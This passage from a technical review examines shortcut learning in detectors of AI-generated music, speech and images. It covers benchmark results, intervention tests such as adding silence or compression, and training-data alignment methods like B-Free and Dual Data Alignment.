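The new detector worked fairly well on altered tracks without having trained on any, so some of its robustness came from the design. It did worse with pitch shifting, which also stretches the sound to restore its original length. Its AUC on pitch-shifted tracks was 0.963, but its F1 fell to 0.279 because many fakes now scored below the threshold. A new threshold might recover some of them.

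The researchers trained the detector on three sets of generated music and acknowledge that it doesn't generalise to other generators. Recognising one decoder's pattern at any speed doesn't help if a new decoder leaves a different pattern.

### Unfamiliar generators and unfamiliar musicians

MUSEBENCH, by Liu and colleagues, allows a broader comparison. It contains 361,166 tracks, including human music, output from ten generators and altered versions. The team tested 11 detectors, nine of which they trained on the benchmark's data. They also retrained those nine with one generator left out at a time. Finally, they tested the detectors on 8,672 human tracks uploaded to the Free Music Archive before 2010, which none of the nine had trained on.

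The table shows five of the nine detectors. The peak-based detector is a simple statistical model from researchers at the streaming service Deezer. M5 analyses the waveform directly, and the others are neural networks that analyse spectrograms.

| Detector | Fakes missed, familiar generators | Fakes missed after pitch and speed changes | Fakes missed, hardest left-out generator | Familiar human music flagged | Unfamiliar human music flagged |
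|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak-based (Deezer) | 2.8% | 93.6% | 97.3% | 2.0% | 5.6% |
| M5 | 1.4% | 26.2% | 96.0% | 9.9% | 24.2% |
| ConvNeXt | 0.2% | 17.0% | 40.1% | 0.2% | 56.5% |
| ResNet18 | 0.0% | 11.3% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 71.6% |
| AST | 0.0% | 4.2% | 7.4% | 0.0% | 20.2% |

The peak-based detector performed much like Afchar and colleagues' network. It missed more than 90% of the tracks from Riffusion, Stable Audio Open and Google's Lyria RealTime when it had not trained on those generators, but only 3.4% of those from MusicGen and 0.5% of those from MAGNeT, which share EnCodec's decoder. It rarely flagged unfamiliar human music, but Liu and colleagues caution that this may partly reflect a tendency to label tracks as human.

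ResNet18 failed in the opposite way. It recognised nearly every track from left-out generators but flagged 71.6% of unfamiliar human music as AI-generated. It had probably learned what the benchmark's own human tracks had in common, and treated other music as fake.

MUSEBENCH does not establish which properties those were. Liu and colleagues matched the style of most generated tracks to the human ones, but the audio came from different sources. They took the Suno and Udio tracks from SONICS, a dataset whose audio, according to Dugelay and colleagues, has 16,000 samples per second. Audio sampled at that rate contains no frequencies above 8,000 Hz, so their absence could have been one cue. Testing on a generator left out of training would not reveal this kind of shortcut, because the human half of the data comes from the same collections in training and testing.

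Two commercial detectors did worse than most of the research systems, although Liu and colleagues could not retrain them on the benchmark. Ircam Amplify missed 28.9% of generated tracks, and 63.6% of them after MP3 compression. Resemble AI, mainly a speech detector, had a balanced accuracy of 46.9%.

### How speech and music detectors fail

Speech detectors can also label fake speech as real when it comes from an unfamiliar decoder. Xu, Li and Zhang (2026), in *What Survives the Codec Shift*, retrained four published detectors on output from older speech synthesisers and six neural codecs, then tested them on fakes from DAC, a codec they had left out of training. The equal error rates (EERs) were 15.7% to 28.2%, but the detectors missed 70% to 79% of the fakes. The EER uses a threshold chosen using the new data, whereas the researchers counted misses at a threshold chosen on familiar data,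 as a user would have to.

Xu, Li and Zhang reduced the misses to 27.9% with a detector that also analyses what remains of a recording after software removes the voice. The remainder contains background sound and traces of speech and of the separation software, and the researchers have not yet determined which of these the detector uses.

How these detectors fail depends more on what they learned to recognise than on whether the sound is speech or music. The best ASVspoof 2021 systems and MUSEBENCH's ResNet18 did well on fakes from new sources but poorly on new real recordings, which suggests they had learned features of particular real collections. The codec-trained speech detectors and Afchar and colleagues' music detector learned the traces of particular decoders, so they can miss fakes from other decoders and may flag real recordings that have passed through a familiar one.

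Speech and music detectors are also vulnerable to different alterations. Trimming the pauses severely affects a speech detector that relies on silence, but would hardly affect a music detector that analyses a random 0.8-second snippet. Playing a recording 10% faster moves every spectral peak that a music detector may rely on, but it only shortens a 0.77-second pause to 0.70 seconds, which is still far longer than the typical pause in a fake.

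## Tests that show which cue a classifier uses

A classifier's high score on new files from the same collection does not show which cue it used. The simplest tests for this examine only the dataset, while the most informative ones change one cue in a file and measure how the classifier's output changes.

### Training on the suspected cue alone

A cue-only baseline is a small classifier that receives only one suspected cue, such as the width of an image or a blank patch from its corner. If it beats guessing on new files, the cue predicts the label in that dataset. For example, silence-only models detected many of the fake recordings in ASVspoof 2019 from the length of a pause alone.

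A baseline that classifies well using only one cue shows that the cue can be learned, but a network trained on the whole files may have relied on something else. A baseline that fails doesn't rule out other shortcuts in the dataset, because it tests only one cue.

The blank-patch method needs a region that cannot contain legitimate evidence, and some images have none. For such images, Erukude and colleagues propose altering the whole image with a Fourier transform, wavelet transform or median filter, then training a classifier on the result. They argue that these operations affect visible content and background bias differently, so the change in accuracy can indicate bias. This is weaker evidence than a blank-patch test provides, because the altered image still contains some visible content as well as background bias.

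Researchers can also compare the classes without training a model. Rubio and colleagues measured eleven acoustic properties of each recording and calculated how much their distributions differed between real and fake speech. In ASVspoof 2019, properties related to silence differed strongly in both the training and test recordings. The difference was smaller in the 2021 test recordings and almost absent from those of ASVspoof 5. But adding ASVspoof 5's training recordings to the 2019 ones increased the difference in the training data, because the organisers had removed it only from the test recordings.

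### Files in which the cue and the label disagree

Researchers can test whether a classifier relies on a cue by examining its errors on exceptions, which are examples that contain the cue but belong to the other class. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, compares how often the classifier assigns the label associated with the cue to these exceptions and to examples without the cue.

The same comparison works for a detector that may treat JPEG compression as a sign of a real photograph. Suppose it labels 60 of 200 JPEG fakes (30%) as real, but only 20 of 200 PNG fakes (10%). If the true rates were equal, the standard error of the difference would be about 4 percentage points. The observed difference of 20 points is about five times that, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

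The result still doesn't prove that the detector uses compression as a cue. The JPEG fakes may come from a different generator, or compression may have erased the evidence that they are fake. *UNMASK* therefore uses this comparison only to choose cues, which it then tests by changing the examples.

*UNMASK* makes the comparison on training data, which can hide a shortcut if the network has memorised the exceptions. For example, in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, Delzer and Bender (2026) trained a network to judge whether a small red square was dark or bright. The brightness of the background matched the label in 98% of the training images.

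| Images | Overall accuracy | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 100% | 100% |
| Validation, same distribution as training | 97.5% | 0% |
| Test, all groups equally common | 51.1% | 1.8% |

Each group combines a label with a background. The network had memorized the 16 exceptions in the training data and failed on nearly all new ones in the worst group. The validation set contained only two images in each rare group, too few for a reliable estimate. If the cue has no exceptions, this test requires making or collecting some.

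### New generators and new real recordings

Cross-generator tests can show that a detector fails on unfamiliar fakes, but not why. An unfamiliar generation trace, the loss of a shortcut, or a new channel can each cause the same drop in performance.

Passing the test is not conclusive either, because a classifier can pass by using a shortcut that all the generators' files share, such as the format difference in GenImage. Testing new fakes with familiar real files, and familiar fakes with new real files, at least shows whether the real or the fake files cause the errors, as it did in ASVspoof 2021.

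Rubio and colleagues trained some detectors on recordings altered only with certain kinds of noise and distortion. For others, they also trimmed silence and added echoes, background noise and codec compression. Detectors trained with the smaller set of alterations had the lowest error rates on ASVspoof 2019 but lost the most accuracy on later editions. The researchers concluded that shortcuts caused most of the loss. The comparison alone cannot establish this, because the larger set could also have prepared the detectors for new recording conditions.

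### How compression moves the scores

A more direct test applies the same change to every file and records what happens to the detector's scores. BIAS-ID, the framework by Ricker and colleagues, does this for images. The score runs from 0 (real) to 1 (fake), and the score shift of an image is

score after the change − score before the change.

The mean score shift is the score shift averaged over a set of images. A positive value means the change moves scores towards "fake" on average. The mean shifts for real and fake images roughly cancel if the change only makes a detector less certain, but not if the detector is biased.

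To summarise a type of change in one number, Ricker and colleagues apply it at several strengths, such as JPEG qualities from 100 down to 10. The aggregated transformation sensitivity is the average over all strengths of

|mean shift on real images + mean shift on fakes|.

It runs from 0 to 2, and would reach 2 only if the change moved every image from one end of the scale to the other in the same direction.

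The three detectors that Ricker and colleagues trained on deliberately balanced or biased data show how the measure behaves:

| Training images | Average shift, real | Average shift, fake | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random compression in both classes | +0.077 | −0.030 | 0.053 |
| Only real images compressed | −0.489 | −0.571 | 1.059 |
| Only fakes compressed | +0.624 | +0.252 | 0.876 |

The measure clearly separated the balanced detector from the two biased ones, and the sign of each shift showed the direction of the bias. A conventional robustness test, which compresses both classes equally and measures accuracy, would have given similar results for the two biased detectors.

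The researchers then tested six published detectors on photographs and matching fakes from several generators. These are the results for JPEG compression:

| Detector | Average shift, real | Average shift, fake | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-Free | +0.045 | −0.093 | 0.075 |
| RINE | +0.149 | −0.148 | 0.150 |
| UnivFD | +0.063 | −0.073 | 0.151 |
| DRCT | +0.218 | −0.065 | 0.184 |
| SPAI | +0.099 | −0.222 | 0.275 |
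| AIDE | −0.547 | −0.528 | 1.074 |

AIDE's aggregate was as high as that of the detector trained with only real images compressed. RINE's average shifts almost cancel across compression strengths, but its aggregate is 0.150 because the measure takes the absolute value separately at each strength. Compression lowered UnivFD's scores in both classes at quality 90 and raised them at quality 10, and averaging these shifts before taking absolute values would have hidden both effects.

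UnivFD also shows that a detector can have little bias and still work badly. Its average score for uncompressed fakes was 0.34, so at a threshold of 0.5 it missed many of them.

The results depended on how the images were changed. When the researchers saved real photographs as WebP at quality 90, the detector DRCT's average score for them rose from 0.34 to 0.83, so it would have flagged many of them as fake. Converting fakes to greyscale lowered the average score from another detector, SPAI, from 0.87 to almost zero. Every detector showed bias under at least one of the changes tested. Testing about 500 images per generator gave nearly the same JPEG results as testing 1,000.

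### Why accuracy can rise in a biased detector

AIDE's accuracy on these images rose with compression because the detector had labeled many uncompressed photographs as fake. Its average score was 0.64 for uncompressed photographs and 0.80 for uncompressed fakes. Saving the images as JPEGs at quality 100, which loses very little detail, lowered the averages to 0.14 and 0.50. Many photographs then scored below the threshold for being labeled fake and were correctly classified as real.

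Suppose a detector flags 65 of 100 photographs and 80 of 100 fakes, so it is right 57.5% of the time. After the images are compressed, it flags 10 photographs and 50 fakes. Its accuracy rises to 70%, although it now misses 30 more fakes. Accuracy rises only because the detector wrongly flagged so many photographs before compression. If it had already classified the photographs correctly, the same shift toward flagging fewer images would only have made it miss more fakes.

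A high aggregate can also occur when the training classes did not differ in compression. If a detector treats "real" as its default answer and compression erases the generation trace it looks for, the scores of fakes fall while those of photographs stay near zero, so the two shifts don't cancel. The shift on real photographs helps to separate these cases, as it did in the GenImage tests. AIDE's large shift on photographs cannot come from lost generation traces, because photographs have none.

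The method works only for properties that someone can change without making a different image. For example, it cannot measure whether a detector associates portraits with fakes.

### Adding silence to fake speech

In an intervention test, researchers change a suspected cue and try to leave the legitimate evidence alone. For example, the exchange test for inpainted images restored the original background around generated content. Rubio and colleagues used a causal graph to develop a similar test for speech.

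In the graph, the mechanism that produced the speech determines the true label and leaves generation and processing traces, while channel effects enter separately. The detector converts the recording into an internal representation, then into a verdict. Rubio and colleagues say that a detector has a shortcut if two conditions hold:

- In the training data, a processing trace is associated with the label, although it does not determine whether speech is fake.
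- The detector's representation still varies with that trace when the generation traces stay the same.

Comparing the distributions of real and fake recordings can establish the first condition, but the second requires an intervention. Nobody can isolate the processing trace directly, so the researchers altered the recordings. They argue that adding silence is the cleanest change because it leaves the speech untouched. Removing a band of frequencies is harder to interpret because it may also hide generation traces.

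They added four seconds of digital silence or noise before or after the speech, either to the fakes only or to all recordings. They measured the detection cost, which combines false alarms and misses according to how serious each is, at a threshold that they had set on the unaltered test recordings. Their main result was the relative rise:

(new cost − original cost) / original cost.

Silence before the fakes raised the cost of a detector trained without trimming to about 65 times the original, a relative rise of 63.73. The relative rise was only 0.49 for a detector trained with trimming. Rubio and colleagues describe the rises for detectors trained with trimming as near zero or negative, and conclude that these detectors no longer depend on silence at all.

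The absolute costs support a weaker conclusion. Multiplying each original cost by one plus the relative rise gives these approximate values:

| Training | Original cost | Silence before fakes | Silence after fakes | Noise before all recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019, no trimming | 0.004 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| ASVspoof 2019, with trimming | 0.203 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| ASVspoof 2019 and 5, no trimming | 0.006 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
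| ASVspoof 2019 and 5, with trimming | 0.261 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.91 |

With silence before the fakes, the detector trained on ASVspoof 2019 without trimming still did slightly better than the one trained with trimming. Its original cost, printed as 0.004, could be anything from 0.0035 to 0.0045 before rounding, which gives a final cost of 0.23 to 0.29, still below the other detector's 0.30. Its cost rose by about 0.25 and the other detector's by about 0.10, a much smaller difference than the relative figures suggest.

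The detector trained without trimming depended on the structure of the pauses, since changing them removed nearly all of its advantage. But trimming did not produce a better detector, even on the altered recordings, and the rise of 0.10 shows that some sensitivity to the pauses remained. Rubio and colleagues acknowledge that training with trimming considerably reduced overall performance.

Adding noise revealed a larger problem in the detector trained on both collections with trimming. Its cost fell when the researchers put noise before only the fakes, but rose to about 0.91 when they put noise before all recordings. The extra errors must therefore have come from the detector labelling real speech as fake when noise preceded it.

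The absolute costs also change two other conclusions. Rubio and colleagues argue that adding data did not remove the shortcut, because the detector trained on both collections without trimming still had a relative rise of 15.6. But its cost after the change was only 0.10, less than half that of the detector trained on ASVspoof 2019 alone. They also report that the effect of noise before fakes almost disappeared on ASVspoof 2021, where the relative rise was 0.67, compared with 65.95 on ASVspoof 2019. But the original cost on ASVspoof 2021 was 0.302, so the absolute rise was about 0.20, compared with 0.26 on ASVspoof 2019.

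Adding four seconds of silence at the start may also have removed almost all of the speech. The detector takes inputs of 64,600 samples, or about 4.04 seconds. If the researchers added the silence before cutting each recording to this length and kept the beginning, only about 0.04 seconds of the original remained, and the detector lost the speech as well as the usual pause. The test with silence at the end is more convincing because it avoids this problem and still raised the cost to about 45 times its original value.

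Rubio and colleagues used telephone codecs as a comparison. Compression with the GSM codec raised the detection cost of both ASVspoof 2019 detectors by similar relative amounts, 0.81 for the one trained without trimming and 0.68 for the one trained with it. A change that affects both detectors alike is more likely to be a domain shift than a shortcut, although relative rises make detectors with different starting costs hard to compare.

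### Heat maps and how to group them

To run an intervention test, someone must already suspect a cue. Heat maps can help find candidates by marking the parts of an image that contributed most to a decision.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, one common method, starts with the network's output and distributes it backwards through the layers. Each unit passes its share of the output, called its relevance, to the units that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and two inputs contributed 2 and 1, those inputs receive 4 and 2. The total stays the same at every layer, so the relevance values of the pixels add up to the output.

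Erukude and colleagues show heat maps from an earlier study in which networks classified chest X-rays for COVID-19. The marked areas were often outside the lungs, and some were outside the body or over printed text. But someone who examines a few maps can easily miss a shortcut that appears in only some images.

In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis to examine many heat maps at once. A program makes a heat map for each image and groups similar maps. A person then inspects each group and judges which strategy it represents. Using this method, the researchers found a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture.

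Delzer and Bender tested the method on nine versions of five image datasets with known shortcuts. It produced usable groups for only five of the nine versions, sometimes after they had adjusted the settings extensively. It failed on both versions of a task in which gender predicted hair colour, probably because gender involves many parts of a face. They had difficulty even though they knew what they were looking for, so they doubt that someone without that knowledge could reproduce the successful groupings.

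### When explanations miss the shortcut

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to use a known artefact and tested three kinds of explanation on them: heat maps, methods that measure a model's response to a named concept, and rankings of influential training examples. None was effective when the user did not know which artefact to look for, especially if the artefact was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Heat maps could also suggest a shortcut in a model that did not use one.

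*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) questions how widely this conclusion applies. It proposes a common measure of whether different types of explanation reveal unknown shortcuts, and argues that some may.

Source traces are particularly hard to find with heat maps, because a map shows which part of an image affected the network's output but not which cue there was responsible. The map highlights a face whether the detector responds to compression traces within it or to a badly generated eye. Delzer and Bender suggest that grouping maps from deeper layers can help when several cues occupy the same place, since those layers often represent the cues separately.

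A heat map also cannot show a cue that is missing from the image. In an experiment in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to identify sheep by an artificial patch and then often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. Tracing such a mistake back to the training images that influenced it revealed the patch.

Several newer methods combine evidence from many files:

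- *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) adds up heat-map values over recognisable parts of images. It found shortcuts that occurred in only a small fraction of them.
- *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance and uses statistical tests to compare the rankings between models.
- Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers*, isolate the moments of sound that explain a decision and use audio-language models to describe them. A language model then extracts recurring concepts for a person to check.

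The audio method suits sounds that a caption can name. It may be less useful for faint codec traces, which listeners often cannot hear.

*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) adds an intervention by altering the regions that its maps identify inside a trained network and measuring the effect on performance. Counterfactual explanations are another kind of intervention, in which a program changes an image as little as possible until the classifier gives a different answer. Delzer and Bender show a case in which the program changed the answer from "not smiling" to "smiling" by darkening a watermark, without changing the mouth. This approach has an extra problem with detectors of AI-generated images, because programs that make realistic changes often use a generator, which can add the traces that the detector detects.

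Even an accurate explanation does not show whether a cue is legitimate. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) points out that heat maps of COVID-19 classifiers marked the left-right labels on X-rays in the same way as disease in the lungs. Recognising the labels as a shortcut required medical knowledge. Tests at other hospitals don't reveal a false cue either if it accompanies the disease everywhere.

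### A speech detector with a separate silence expert

Another approach is to build the detector from parts with known purposes. In *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores*, Negroni, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained five small networks, called experts, to each recognise a different flaw in synthetic speech: irregular pitch, overly smooth spectra, damaged phase, irregular energy or artificial tones. They trained each expert on real recordings and copies with only that expert's flaw simulated.

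The researchers converted each expert's output into a log-likelihood ratio,

log(probability of this evidence if fake / probability of this evidence if real).

A value of 0 favours neither answer, and log 3 means the evidence is three times as likely if the recording is fake as if it is real. Adding the five values gives the detector's verdict. This treats the experts as independent, which is only an approximation.

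The researchers then added a sixth expert for the length of pauses. They trained it on real recordings and copies with shorter, more regular pauses. Because the detector adds the values, they could include or remove this expert without retraining the others. Including it reduced the equal error rate on ASVspoof 2019 from 19.76% to about 12%.

The silence expert had its greatest influence on a synthesiser that combined Tacotron 2 and WaveRNN. The average values of the other five experts added up to −0.48, which slightly favoured "real". The silence expert's average was +2.27, equivalent to odds of almost 10 to 1 in favour of "fake". This raised the total to +1.79, so pauses alone changed the typical verdict on this system from "real" to "fake".

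This control measures how much the silence expert contributes to this detector, but it does not show whether other detectors use silence. Removing the expert may not remove all the influence of pauses, because the energy expert checks for sudden drops in energy, and Negroni and colleagues attribute one of its strong responses to unnaturally blank silences.

The detector with known parts was also much less accurate than other detectors, which have equal error rates below 1% on the same benchmark. A named cue can also be easy to understand but unreliable on new data. On SpoofCeleb, a newer collection of speech recorded in everyday conditions, the expert for overly smooth spectra gave real recordings a higher average value (0.31) than fakes (0.24).

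### A procedure for testing a detector

1. List the ways in which the real and fake files differ, such as format, size, compression history, silence and volume. Train a small classifier on each property to find out which ones predict the label.
2. Set the detector's threshold on familiar data and keep it fixed. Using files outside the training data, measure errors separately for real files with the cue, real files without it, fakes with it and fakes without it.
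3. Change the cue in the real files only, then in the fakes only, then in both. Use several strengths and record the scores as well as the errors.
4. Check that the altered files still contain the legitimate evidence after the detector has cropped or resized them.
5. Repeat the test with a control that processes the files in a similar way but leaves the cue in place.
6. Compare the absolute error rates or costs before and after each change. A large ratio may only mean that the original value was close to zero.
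7. Test new fakes with familiar real files, and new real files with familiar fakes.
8. Examine heat maps of correct and incorrect decisions for cues missing from the list, and test any new suspect by changing it.

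## Removing shortcuts by matching the training data

Developers can prevent a shortcut by removing the cue from the training data. If real and fake files share content, format and size, a network cannot use those properties to tell them apart. Similarly, developers can trim the silence from both real and fake speech so that a network cannot rely on it.

In the earlier example, 95% of the photographs and 5% of the fakes are JPEGs, with 1,000 files in each class. The developer then replaces the fakes with new ones, saving each in the same format as one of the photographs.

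| Format | Photographs | Fakes before matching | Share fake before | Fakes after matching | Share fake after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 950 | 50 | 5% | 950 | 50% |
| PNG | 50 | 950 | 95% | 50 | 50% |

Matching lowers the accuracy of the rule "JPEG means real" from 95% to 50%, so a network gains nothing by learning it.

Matching real and fake images on one property at a time can leave a shortcut in place. Suppose half the photographs are large JPEGs and half are small PNGs, while half the fakes are small JPEGs and half are large PNGs. Each format and each size is equally common in both classes, but the combination of format and size identifies every fake. Developers can avoid this by pairing each photograph with a synthetic counterpart that has the same content, format and size.

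### Augmentation must treat both classes alike

Augmentation takes less work. A program randomly alters the training files, for example by compressing or blurring them. It has to alter both classes in the same way. If it compresses only the fakes, compression becomes a sign of a fake, as it did for one of the detectors that Ricker and colleagues biased on purpose.

Processing both classes the same way weakens an existing difference between them but may not remove it. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of photographs and fakes, all the photographs are JPEGs and all the fakes are PNGs, and the program compresses a random half of each class as JPEG. The rule "JPEG means real" is still right for every photograph and for the uncompressed half of the fakes, or 75% of the files. Compressing every file gives both classes the same format but leaves them with different compression histories, as happened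 with GenImage.

In 2020, Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues trained an influential detector on photographs and images from a single GAN, ProGAN, augmented with random blur and compression. Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues (2024) write in *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* that the augmentation and the 20 categories of training images both helped it recognise other generators. But when they tested it on seven later generators and on images from three social networks, its balanced accuracy was between 49.5% and 50.7%, no better than guessing. It still scored 99.7% on ProGAN images in another benchmark. Augmentation had made the cues it relied on more robust, but those cues did not carry over to the later generators.

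Augmenting both classes identically can even create a difference between them. Sundara Rajan, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images*, found this in a detector that Corvi and colleagues published in 2022. Its training fakes were all 256 pixels a side, while many of its photographs were larger. During training, a program cropped a random portion of each image and resized it to 256 pixels a side. The resizing could only enlarge portions of the fakes, but it shrank many portions of the photographs. As a result, the detector became much more likely to accept a fake as real if the fake was shrunk, and more likely to flag a photograph as fake if the photograph was enlarged.

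### Passing photographs through an autoencoder

Sundara Rajan and colleagues avoided this problem by making their fakes from real photographs. They passed 179,257 images from COCO and LSUN, two large photograph collections, through the autoencoder of an early latent diffusion model, without running the diffusion network. Each copy kept the original's content and size but gained the decoder's marks. Images generated by such a model also pass through its decoder, so a network that learns these marks should recognise generated images too.

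The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on the photographs and copies in two ways. In one, each training batch was a random mixture. In the other, every photograph appeared in the same batch as its copy, with the same crop and the same random alterations.

They tested the detectors on 3,000 real images and on 3,000 fakes from each of six sources, including Midjourney and several open models. They also tested them on copies of the images altered with random compression, resizing, blur and colour changes. The table compares both versions of the detector with Corvi and colleagues' detector, which was trained on the same photographs and with the same method, but with fully generated fakes. Playground is a generator with a diffusion network about three times as large as the early model's.

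| Training fakes | Playground fakes caught | Playground fakes caught, altered | Midjourney fakes caught, altered | Real images accepted, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully generated | 82.1% | 24.3% | 50.5% | 98.4% |
| Autoencoder copies, random batches | 94.9% | 61.3% | 70.7% | 99.9% |
| Autoencoder copies, paired batches | 99.5% | 76.4% | 72.4% | 99.5% |

Aligned pairs also reduced the amount of data needed. Trained on 1,000 photographs and 1,000 copies, the random-batch version caught 83.4% of fakes at a false-alarm rate of 5%, compared with 46.5% for a detector trained on the same number of generated fakes. With 100,000 of each, the rates rose to 99.7% and 95.8%.

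In another experiment, the researchers replaced the photographs with 100,000 abstract patterns drawn by short graphics programs. A detector trained on these patterns and their autoencoder copies caught at least 98% of unaltered fakes from every source, but it accepted only 85% of real images, compared with 99.7% for a detector trained on photographs. A detector can learn the decoder's marks from training images that don't look like the test images, but photographs help it learn what authentic images look like.

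Some training photographs had traces of WebP compression that the autoencoder failed to reproduce in its copies, so the detector learned to associate WebP with real images. Stronger WebP compression sharply lowered this detector's scores for fakes. The detector trained on abstract patterns, which contained no such traces, was much less sensitive to WebP compression.

The method also failed on images from FLUX.1-dev, whose latent code has 16 values at each grid position instead of the four common in earlier Stable Diffusion models. The paired-batch version detected only 25.9% of these images, and the random-batch version 9.6%.

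### Regenerating photographs and editing their content

Guillaro and colleagues used a diffusion model to make the copies for training their detector, B-Free. They gave 51,517 COCO photographs to the inpainting version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 without marking any area for replacement, so the model regenerated each picture with the same content. This left traces at lower frequencies than an autoencoder round trip does.

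They also had the model replace an object in each photograph, once with another of the same category and once with something from a different category. For each of these three generated versions, they made a copy with the original background restored, so each photograph had six fakes, for a total of 309,102. They then trained DINOv2 on 504-by-504-pixel crops and didn't shrink the images, because shrinking would have erased fine traces.

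The table shows how different fake training images affected the results, averaged over the same ten groups of test images that the 2020 detector failed on. All versions used random blur and compression.

| Training fakes | AUC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Generated from captions of the photographs | 0.935 | 61.9% |
| Autoencoder copies | 0.946 | 80.7% |
| Autoencoder copies and same-category edits | 0.955 | 83.9% |
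| Regenerated copies | 0.947 | 81.4% |
| Regenerated copies and same-category edits | 0.980 | 92.2% |
| The same, with different-category edits | 0.990 | 95.2% |
| The same, with more augmentation | 0.993 | 96.4% |

The detector trained on captioned fakes ranked most fakes above most photographs, as its AUC shows, but the usual threshold separated them poorly. Matching the fakes' content more closely to the photographs' corrected much of this. Running the diffusion model added only 0.7 points to the accuracy achieved by training on plain autoencoder copies, but 8.3 points once the training data included edits.

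The edits both introduced new objects and restored backgrounds, so the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed. Training on restored backgrounds may explain why B-Free lost less accuracy than other detectors when Nebioglu and colleagues restored the backgrounds of inpainted images.

B-Free's data also improved other detectors. RINE, an older detector, averaged 65.0% on the same test images when trained on Wang and colleagues' ProGAN data and 83.2% when trained on B-Free's. Training the whole network also helped. When Guillaro and colleagues trained only the last layer of DINOv2, accuracy was 68.5%, compared with 95.2% when they trained the whole network.

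B-Free did less well on some other test sets. Its balanced accuracy was 89.3% on GenImage when real and fake images were equally compressed, and 68.7% on the BigGAN images in that benchmark. The AUC for BigGAN was 0.941, so the threshold was again part of the problem. Guillaro and colleagues expect the detector to fail on generators that work in a completely different way.

### Matching the fine detail

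Chen, Xi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable* that autoencoder copies still differ from photographs in a way unrelated to generation. In their data, the copies had more energy at high frequencies. They suggest that JPEG compression had removed fine detail from the photographs and the decoder had put some back. SAFE, a detector that analyses frequencies, flagged 93% of the copies, but far fewer after the researchers removed the highest frequencies.

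This seems to contradict Nebioglu and colleagues' finding that a round trip weakens fine detail. The photographs may explain the difference. A round trip removes sensor noise, but if compression has already removed most of it, the decoder can add more fine detail than it takes away. The experiment with SAFE also has another possible explanation, because the highest frequencies can contain genuine traces of upsampling.

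Chen and colleagues' method, Dual Data Alignment (DDA), makes each training fake in three steps:

1. Pass a photograph through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1.
2. Split the photograph and the copy into frequencies with a cosine transform. Wherever the horizontal or vertical frequency exceeds a threshold, replace the copy's coefficient with the photograph's.
3. Mix the result with the photograph, pixel by pixel:

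   r × photograph + (1 − r) × copy,

   where r is a random number between 0 and a chosen maximum.

The best threshold was 0.5. If this means half the frequency range in each direction, three-quarters of the coefficients come from the photograph. At r = 0.5, mixing also halves any remaining difference between the two images, so the detector has to learn a much fainter trace, mostly at lower frequencies. However, step 2 also discards any genuine decoder traces at high frequencies.

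The researchers trained DINOv2 on about 11,800 COCO photographs and the same number of fakes. To measure the effect of steps 2 and 3, they also trained the same network on plain autoencoder copies. The table shows balanced accuracy on four test sets. It also includes DDA's scores from a later comparison in *Reduce the Artifact Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026). DRCT-2M contains images from 16 variants of latent diffusion.

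| Test set | Plain copies | DDA | DDA in the later comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenImage, fakes compressed | 86.2% | 95.5% | 91.7% |
| DRCT-2M | 95.8% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
| Synthbuster | 85.2% | 94.6% | 90.1% |
| Chameleon | 62.8% | 74.3% | 82.4% |

The extra steps helped most on the sets where plain copies did worst. They also raised the share of FLUX images detected from 64% to 87%. Leaving out the pixel mixing in step 3 lowered accuracy, but varying the maximum for r between 0.2 and 0.8 made little difference.

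The scores from the two papers differ by up to 8 points, so a small lead is weak evidence that one detector is better than another. For example, Chen and colleagues report 99.0% for DDA and 98.1% for B-Free on five Synthbuster generators.

DDA's accuracy also depended on the network. Replacing DINOv2 with CLIP lowered its average accuracy over seven test sets from 90.6% to 83.3%, and a ResNet could not learn the task. Chen and colleagues infer that the remaining traces are harder to learn than those in plain copies, which a ResNet-50 had learned easily. They also noticed similar traces in some smartphone photographs, probably from AI-based enhancement in the camera.

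### When the decoder's trace is the only difference left

Matching real examples with their autoencoder reconstructions can leave the decoder's trace as the only reliable signal. A detector trained on these pairs may mistake fakes without that trace for real examples, as Afchar and colleagues' music detector did.

Li and colleagues tested how far the learned trace carries over by running detectors on COCO photographs that had gone through different autoencoders, with the high frequencies matched as in DDA. Both detectors in the table correctly classified at least 99% of the original photographs as real.

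| Autoencoder that made the test copies | Copies caught by Sundara Rajan and colleagues' detector | Copies caught by DDA |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 99.1% | 99.7% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 82.5% | 95.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 55.4% | 68.1% |
| FLUX.1 | 3.6% | 50.2% |

A trained classifier can therefore recognise several related decoders, whereas the reconstruction test in *Déjà VAE* needed the exact one. But both detectors did much worse on the newer autoencoders. In the same study, DDA detected 89.9% of fully generated FLUX images but only 50.2% of FLUX copies. This may be partly because generated images contain other evidence, but the matched frequencies also made the copies harder to detect.

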